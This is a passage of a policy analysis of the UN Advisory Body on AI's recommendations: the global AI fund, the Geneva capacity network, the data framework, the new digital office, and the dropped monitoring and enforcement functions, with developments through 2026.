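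The plan also changes who would govern the fund. The Advisory Body had wanted civil society on the fund's board. In paragraph 38 of Guterres's report, donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including beneficiaries, sit on the steering committee, and civil society is named only as a member of an advisory group.

In February 2026, Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the fund's target was $3 billion, UN News (2026) reported. The money would build basic capacity in developing countries, including skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN India. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he warned that without international cooperation AI could widen inequality between countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he would soon present recommendations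 for the fund, as he told the conference.

Almost two years after the Advisory Body proposed the fund, it was still at the recommendation stage. No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to it. Its main advocate leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes. His successor will have to decide whether to keep pushing for the fund.

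### The network that opened in Geneva

The capacity network did better, perhaps because countries could join by offering centres they already had. According to a summary in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), Saudi Arabia and Kenya took the initiative at the General Assembly, following the Advisory Body's recommendation. Zawya reported that, at a meeting in Riyadh, the two governments urged others to join. Guterres had helped: in paragraph 62 of his financing report, he invited countries to create "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offer them to a UN-supported network.

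The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). One founding member, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already trained officials and researchers from the global South in AI ethics and security governance. In his July speech, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, so interest may extend somewhat beyond the signatories.

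The new network plans to develop training programmes, share knowledge and "promote open computing infrastructure". The training closely follows recommendation 4. The computing plan is vaguer, since the Advisory Body had wanted the centres to make computing power available to researchers, and the network could promote infrastructure without doing that.

Demand for shared computing hardware continues. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is close to what the Advisory Body had expected the network and the fund to provide together. Training people costs less than providing GPUs, and without the fund the network has no obvious way to pay for the GPUs.

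### How the consultation produced a data framework

The interim report covered data but did not propose a separate function for it. One of its five guiding principles was that governments should build AI governance "in step with data governance" (paragraph 51), and function 5 included shared data sets. Respondents to the consultation wanted functions that would put the principle into practice.

The sharpest criticism, in paragraph 142, is that the interim report had not adequately explained how companies' ways of collecting, using and concealing training data threaten people's rights and concentrate economic power. Box 7 summarises the concerns of different groups. Governments asked for international guidelines and stressed privacy and fair use. Academics wanted early action. Civil society and international organisations wanted AI developers to have non-exclusive access to training data,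 so that the largest companies could not keep the best sources to themselves. Companies accepted the need for privacy laws but saw rules on data as a complement to rules on AI.

Recommendation 6 proposes a global framework for AI training data. It would define terms and principles, set common standards for recording where data came from and how developers used it, and create ways to exchange data. The Advisory Body suggested that the UN Commission on International Trade Law might start the process. That commission writes model laws on subjects such as electronic commerce and cloud computing for countries to adopt if they choose.

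One proposed way to exchange data is a data trust, in which people or organisations put their data under the control of trustees, who let others use it only on terms the owners have set (box 14). Farmers could, for example, release their soil records for training a crop model but forbid anyone to sell them to insurers. The framework would also offer model agreements, with standard terms that a start-up in one country could use to get data from another without drafting a contract from scratch. A third proposal was a well-governed marketplace for anonymised data.

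The Advisory Body limited the data framework in two ways. The results "need not be binding law" (paragraph 170), and the framework would neither create new rights over data nor determine how existing rights apply internationally (paragraph 175). These limits fit the body's instructions to respect national prerogatives and would let work begin without a treaty. They also leave the complaint about rights largely unanswered. Standards on the origin of data might reveal that a developer had used someone's work, but national law would still determine whether that person could object or claim payment.

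The economic argument has a similar problem. In paragraph 169 the Advisory Body called the market for AI data "something of a 'wild west'" and criticised exclusive contracts. In paragraph 176 it warned that, without a global framework, countries would compete by loosening their rules. Voluntary model contracts are a weak remedy for either problem, because a company that profits from an exclusive deal has little reason to choose a more open one. They would be more useful where both sides want to share data but lack the lawyers to do it safely. The Advisory Body acknowledges in box 14 that even data trusts rely on dedicated laws, so national parliaments would have to act as well.

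Governments took a looser approach in the Compact. They supported national data governance frameworks that can work together, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. They also asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. The group covers data governance for development in general, so it has to divide its attention between AI training data and the other ways governments and companies use data.

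### An office instead of a supervisory structure

The "new organizational structure" in paragraph 53 of the interim report was to handle both coordination and supervision, while the AI office in recommendation 7 of the final report would coordinate but not supervise. Besides supporting the other proposals, the office would advise the Secretary-General, bring UN bodies together, and stay in touch with companies, civil society and academics. The Advisory Body had found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation, and it chose something "light" and "agile" that the UN could realistically achieve within a year (paragraphs 181–182).

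Box 15 shows the loss of supervision. The office would monitor only its own work and report to governments every three months. Neither governments nor companies would have to report to it. Many of its first-year tasks are preparatory, such as recruiting the scientific panel, planning the network and the fund, and reviewing AI policies around the world.

The UN had a real coordination problem. The 44 UN bodies that responded to a February 2024 survey reported 50 documents on AI governance between them, but none of these bodies had a mandate to deal with AI as a whole (paragraph 77). The Advisory Body argued in paragraph 183 that one office could support the panel, the dialogue, the standards exchange and the network with lower overheads than several organisations could. The UN could lend it staff from other agencies and use existing administrative procedures. The argument is plausible, but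 the Advisory Body gave no budget or staff numbers to support it.

Global Partners Digital feared that the savings would leave outside groups with less access. Digital policy at the UN has traditionally been spread across many institutions and forums. Each has difficulty including outsiders, but a group that isn't heard in one can try another. In its final report, the Advisory Body proposed putting most of the new work into a single office, which Global Partners Digital expected to be in New York and thought might be "more closed and opaque". The Advisory Body included outreach to civil society in the office's mandate and described a "hub and spoke" model with links to other UN bodies. Neither gives outside groups a right to take part, so their access would depend on how the office's leaders chose to run it.

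The General Assembly established the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, according to the office's website. It is the focal point for digital and emerging technologies across the UN system, so AI is only part of its work. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, was previously the Envoy on Technology, so the new office looks more like an upgrade of the Envoy's office than a new institution for AI.

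In practice it does much of what the Advisory Body wanted from an AI office. It led the work on the financing report, and in July 2026 it announced a collaboration with the African Telecommunications Union on AI capacity, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*. But it does not have the central position that Global Partners Digital feared. Governments divided the secretariat of the Global Dialogue among four UN bodies and offices. This leaves outside groups more points of access but gives up some of the savings that the Advisory Body had expected from a single office.

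## Why did monitoring, emergency response and enforcement drop out?

The Advisory Body said it left monitoring, emergency response and enforcement out of its recommendations mainly because nobody had yet made the case for them and governments did not want an expensive new organisation. The second reason is better supported, because governments later cut back even the weaker proposals. The Advisory Body still listed most of these functions as tasks for an agency that governments might one day need, and it named some developments that could justify creating one.

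### What the interim report asked for

The interim report was much more cautious about global enforcement than about monitoring, emergency response and enforcement by member states. In paragraph 70, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that capabilities "must be created at a global level" to monitor, report and rapidly respond to threats to international stability. In paragraph 49, it wrote that binding norms "enforced by member states consistently are needed" to put public interests ahead of private ones. In paragraph 73, it wrote only that it "cannot rule out" a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

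The interim report's clear commitment, then, was to enforcement by national governments. This is easy to miss because the report's chart ranks the functions by hardness and puts compliance at the top. The law professor David Kaye, who was not a member of the advisory body, described function 7 as a compliance role based on binding norms and enforcement. But Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, also called the functions "aspirational", because the members had not said which of them were advisable at the time.

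The case for function 6 was based on dangers that cross borders. AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, help attackers disable critical infrastructure, or power autonomous weapons. Bots might spread false information fast enough to damage markets. The members would not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control". They suggested one possible approach based on how central banks guard against risks to the whole financial system, instead of checking each bank in isolation (paragraph 71). For AI, this could mean looking for a flaw in one widely used model before it causes failures in thousands of companies at once.

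Function 7 had gentler models. States would report on their own conduct, as they do on the SDGs and in the Universal Periodic Review, where governments examine one another's human rights records. Global forums could help settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization does.

The three slowest subfunctions are also milder than their names suggest. "Enforcement" (subfunction 13) consists of mutual reassurance, information sharing that protects commercial and military secrets, dispute resolution and liability schemes. It includes no inspections, fines or sanctions. "Monitoring and verification" (subfunction 15) would apply only "where appropriate".

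The off-switches in subfunction 14, "stabilization and response", were the most drastic idea. The members did not specify which systems would have one or who could use it. A company and its home government would have to agree in advance that outsiders could shut down a commercial product. Even then, a switch could not shut down copies of a model that users had already downloaded.

### How incident reporting became voluntary

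The interim report (paragraph 72) proposed that reporting on AI draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's (WHO) surveillance of disease. States have legal duties to report in both fields. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to alert any other states that could be affected by an accident. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency.

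In its final report, the Advisory Body reduced monitoring and emergency response to one purpose of the policy dialogue. Under recommendation 2(c), participants would voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies to respond.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI system to shut down hospital networks in one country, and hospitals in 20 others have the same weakness. The global capability proposed in the interim report would have detected the attack and helped governments respond quickly. Under recommendation 2(c), the affected country's government could choose to describe the attack at the next dialogue, perhaps six months later. If its agencies had coped easily, the recommendation would not cover the attack, even though the other 20 countries would need the warning just as much.

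The members still compared incident sharing with the work of the two UN agencies (paragraph 208), and they suggested workshops on which incidents to track and report (paragraph 108). But a voluntary scheme fits badly with their complaint in paragraph 41 that compliance in AI governance "rests on voluntarism". Governments then left incident sharing off the agenda of the Global Dialogue.

Emergency response is harder to trace because it is not in the label that figure 5 of the final report keeps for function 6, "Reporting and peer review". That label better fits the Universal Periodic Review, which the interim report had put under function 7.

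### Did treaties have to come first?

In paragraph 50, the Advisory Body attributed its doubts to feedback on the interim report. According to this feedback, any institution for the harder functions would first require treaty obligations, and the case for such institutions "in governing AI as a technology" was "not yet made".

The treaty argument is strong for enforcement. Inspectors need a legal right to enter a laboratory, and they cannot find a breach where there is no obligation. The Advisory Body counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and 23 of them are binding (paragraph 74). None of the 29 UN documents that deal specifically with AI is binding. A monitor could therefore check some uses of AI against existing law, but it would have no UN treaty on AI to give it access.

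The argument is weaker for monitoring and reporting, because the final report itself contains counterexamples. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to warn of risks to the financial system, and the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Neither depends on a treaty (paragraph 204). The task force reviews how well its standards are followed, and governments and companies that ignore them damage their reputations (box 16). This is reporting and peer review, which is what both reports call function 6.

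If treaties have to come first, the next step is to negotiate one. The interim report had allowed for this with its subfunction on norm elaboration, but the final report has no equivalent recommendation for AI in general. The Advisory Body urged governments to negotiate a treaty only on autonomous weapons, and 120 states already supported such a treaty (box 3). It also wanted clear red lines against unlawful uses, including letting AI select and attack targets on its own. The phrase "as a technology" may explain the difference, since someone can favour strict rules for weapons and still doubt that the UN should police AI as a whole.

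### Had nobody made the case?

The Advisory Body's risk survey gives some support to the claim that the case was unproven. Fewer than half of the experts were concerned or very concerned about unintended actions by autonomous AI systems, the category that included loss of human control. But 75 per cent were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, and 72 per cent about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Function 6 was meant to deal with such dangers.

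The written feedback was also divided. The Advisory Body reported in box 7 that some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth" that would go beyond coordination. It described accountability for harmful AI as a common concern and noted suggested ways to provide remedies. It did not say who thought the case unproven or how many respondents agreed. It received more than 250 submissions and could have given a count by type of respondent. Without one, readers cannot tell whether paragraph 50 reflects most of the feedback or the objections of a few respondents.

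Two months before the interim report, *Global AI Governance and the UN* (Nabil, 2023) urged the UN to evaluate possible institutions more systematically, pointing out that a research centre like CERN and a regulator like the atomic energy agency would do fundamentally different jobs. The Advisory Body drew lessons from both in box 16, but advised against focusing too heavily on which existing institution suited AI best. It did not compare specific designs for an AI agency, so its doubts apply more to the general idea than to any detailed proposal.

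### What governments would accept

In paragraph 181 the Advisory Body gave its political reason: member states had not shown "much appetite" for "an expensive new organization". This is an argument against a new agency, but it does not settle what should happen to monitoring, emergency response and enforcement. The interim report had allowed a network of institutions to perform these functions, and an existing UN body could keep a register of incidents for far less than an agency would cost. The Advisory Body also did not estimate the cost of an agency.

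Still, it was a sound judgement of what governments would accept. The United States later voted against appointing a scientific panel with no power over anyone, and governments cut the dialogue to one short meeting a year. A proposal for inspectors would probably have met much stronger resistance.

### How the members explained the decision

*What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023) reported that a UN agency for AI seemed a possible outcome of the Advisory Body's work when Guterres launched it. By May 2024, co-chair Carme Artigas had turned against the idea. "I don't think there is room for an agency," she told the Portuguese news agency Lusa (Notícias ao Minuto, *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July*). She wanted a small coordination office instead. She said this after the deadline for written submissions but before the members' last meeting in Singapore. One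 of the two co-chairs had therefore formed a view by then, though the rest of the group may not have.

At a press conference in Geneva on 27 August 2024, an Associated Press journalist asked Artigas how the UN could ensure that countries treated standards as more than a guidebook (UNOG Newsroom, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). She replied by describing the UN's experience and its coordinating role. A Reuters journalist also asked whether the group had consulted governments, and she said it had consulted independent experts and shared its recommendations with governments at information meetings.

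That answer makes paragraph 181 harder to assess, because it presents the governments' lack of appetite as something the Advisory Body's members learned in consultations. The members could have heard objections at a presentation to member states in January 2024 or at updates in March and April, all listed in Annex C. But the Advisory Body did not say which governments objected or what they objected to.

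Artigas also told the journalists that the world was short of accountability and of transparency in companies' research. She spoke of setting up "monitoring systems that make companies accountable". The final report, published three weeks later, recommended no such system.

In November 2024 she defended the decision on different grounds. She argued that many treaties and organisations already cover AI and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation, according to *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency for AI* (Burleigh, 2024). Her examples were the Geneva Convention for defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property. Avoiding duplication is a good reason to use existing bodies where they have the necessary powers. The Geneva Convention is a less convincing example, because the Advisory Body had supported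 a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its members had also observed in paragraph 200 that the nuclear regime shows that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient".

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer and member of the Advisory Body, left the question more open. On the day the final report appeared, she told Silicon Republic (*UN AI body*) that plans for an agency with enforcement functions "should continue to be discussed". She thought this necessary for AI governance to be fully effective. She worried most about autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI, and about how easily criminals and terrorists could repurpose civilian systems.

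### Did companies influence the decision?

In February 2024, Kaye asked whether the final report would "hesitate" in the face of resistance from the most powerful players in AI. After the report came out, Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, warned in Asia Times that the Advisory Body might be biased towards commercial interests because it included people from Microsoft, Mozilla, Sony, Collinear AI and OpenAI. She did not discuss the decision on an agency.

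At the Geneva press conference, a journalist asked whether technology companies had too much influence on the group. Artigas disagreed and pointed to its members from civil society and academia. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, another member, thought the companies' point of view was useful.

None of this shows that industry members blocked an agency. At least one industry leader, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had wanted a strong one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Nabil noted. The terms of reference are firmer evidence of a constraint, because their instruction to respect industry's prerogatives applied to the whole group, whatever its company members thought.

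### The agency held in reserve

The final report ends its recommendations with a section called "An international AI agency?". In paragraph 195 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that governments might need a stronger institution if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". Paragraph 209 lists six tasks that it could have:

| Possible task of an agency (2024) | Closest task in the interim report (2023) |
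|---|---|
| Develop and spread standards and norms for AI safety | Standard setting and norm elaboration |
| Monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law | Global monitoring under function 6 |
| Receive and investigate reports of incidents or misuse, and report serious breaches | Incident reporting under function 6 |
| Verify compliance with international obligations | Monitoring and verification |
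| Coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents | Emergency response under function 6 and accountability under function 7 |
| Promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI | Shared resources under function 5 |

This agency could investigate incidents as well as receive reports of them, which would make it stronger in that respect than anything in the interim report. The off-switches are gone, and enforcement is no longer a separate task, although paragraph 195 includes "enforcement powers" in its description of the stronger institution.

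The members thought the nuclear model would only partly suit such an agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency is based on a bargain in which states share the benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees against making weapons. It has comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states, backed by inspections, monitoring and the threat of action by the UN Security Council (box 16). But nuclear programmes use specific materials, and states control much of the infrastructure. AI, by contrast, is a vague category with a huge range of uses, and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The members also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive or hard to hide (paragraph 201).

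These differences matter less for the most advanced systems. In a footnote, the members observed that a given AI system gets cheaper over time, while advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive. Only a few organisations can afford to build them, and their large computing facilities are easier to find than a copied program. An inspection regime limited to those developers would face fewer of the problems in paragraph 201, but it would still miss cheap weapons built from older models.

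### When would governments need to reconsider?

In the interim report the Advisory Body had asked the public what should trigger red lines for AI, and how anyone would police them. Paragraph 207 of the final report gives a partial answer, with three possible thresholds for moving towards an agency:

- the prospect that developers will create AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
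- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the AI systems of 2024.

The members did not define a test for any of these thresholds or assign anyone to decide when AI had reached one. A formal process would depend on member states. The threshold on control is especially hard to apply because it requires only a "prospect" of uncontrollable systems. The members had already refused in 2023 to rule out a rogue AI, and in paragraph 42 of the final report they wrote that nobody understood AI well enough to "fully control its outputs". Read literally, the threshold was nearly met when they wrote it.

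Assaad disputed their premise in Asia Times. She accepted that some systems are "black boxes", but argued that engineers have a good technical understanding of AI in general. Her objection is fair for AI as a broad category, but it answers less well a worry about the most advanced models, which the threshold on control is about.

The members also warned that, because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late" (paragraph 206). They proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would look out for such threats. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on these threats for its quarterly digests (paragraph 208). But recommendation 1 devotes those digests to AI's uses for the SDGs, and governments later replaced them with optional briefs. The watching brief therefore has no guaranteed place in the panel's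 work.

The scientific panel could still take on monitoring. According to a United Nations transcript, its co-chair Maria Ressa told governments that they had created the world's first standing independent scientific body on AI, "a body with a mandate". Under that mandate, the panel can warn governments about a threat, but it cannot make a developer stop.

The evidence from 2026 is more relevant to the danger of waiting than to any single threshold. In March, Guterres told the panel that it was "in a race against time" and said AI was in "a high level of acceleration", according to UN News' *'The world is looking to you for clarity'* (2026). Speed alone is not one of the thresholds, but it makes the members' 2024 judgement about superintelligence a poor guide to current systems.

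### Attempts to revive the harder functions

Governments gave neither the panel nor the dialogue any power to verify or enforce. They also excluded military AI from both, although it was one of the fields in which the interim report had claimed "unique legitimacy" for the UN to develop norms. Guterres has continued to press for more, calling in late 2026 for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI, according to Xinhua. Governments would have to negotiate its powers.

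A more specific proposal came from outside the UN in July 2026, when PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* argued for a multilateral presence inside AI laboratories, modeled on nuclear safeguards. Companies would gain a safety guarantee that would be credible beyond Washington and London, and some protection from a patchwork of agreements with individual countries. These benefits give companies a reason to cooperate, which the interim report's monitoring plans lacked.

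The main obstacle is that the United States and China dominate advanced AI, and neither has shown much interest in opening its laboratories. In response, PassBlue cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. In 1953 rivalry between Washington and Moscow seemed to make nuclear safeguards impossible, yet the agency was operating four years later. This shows that rivals can change their minds when each wants to see what the other is doing. But four years is a long wait if governments begin only after AI has reached one of the thresholds.
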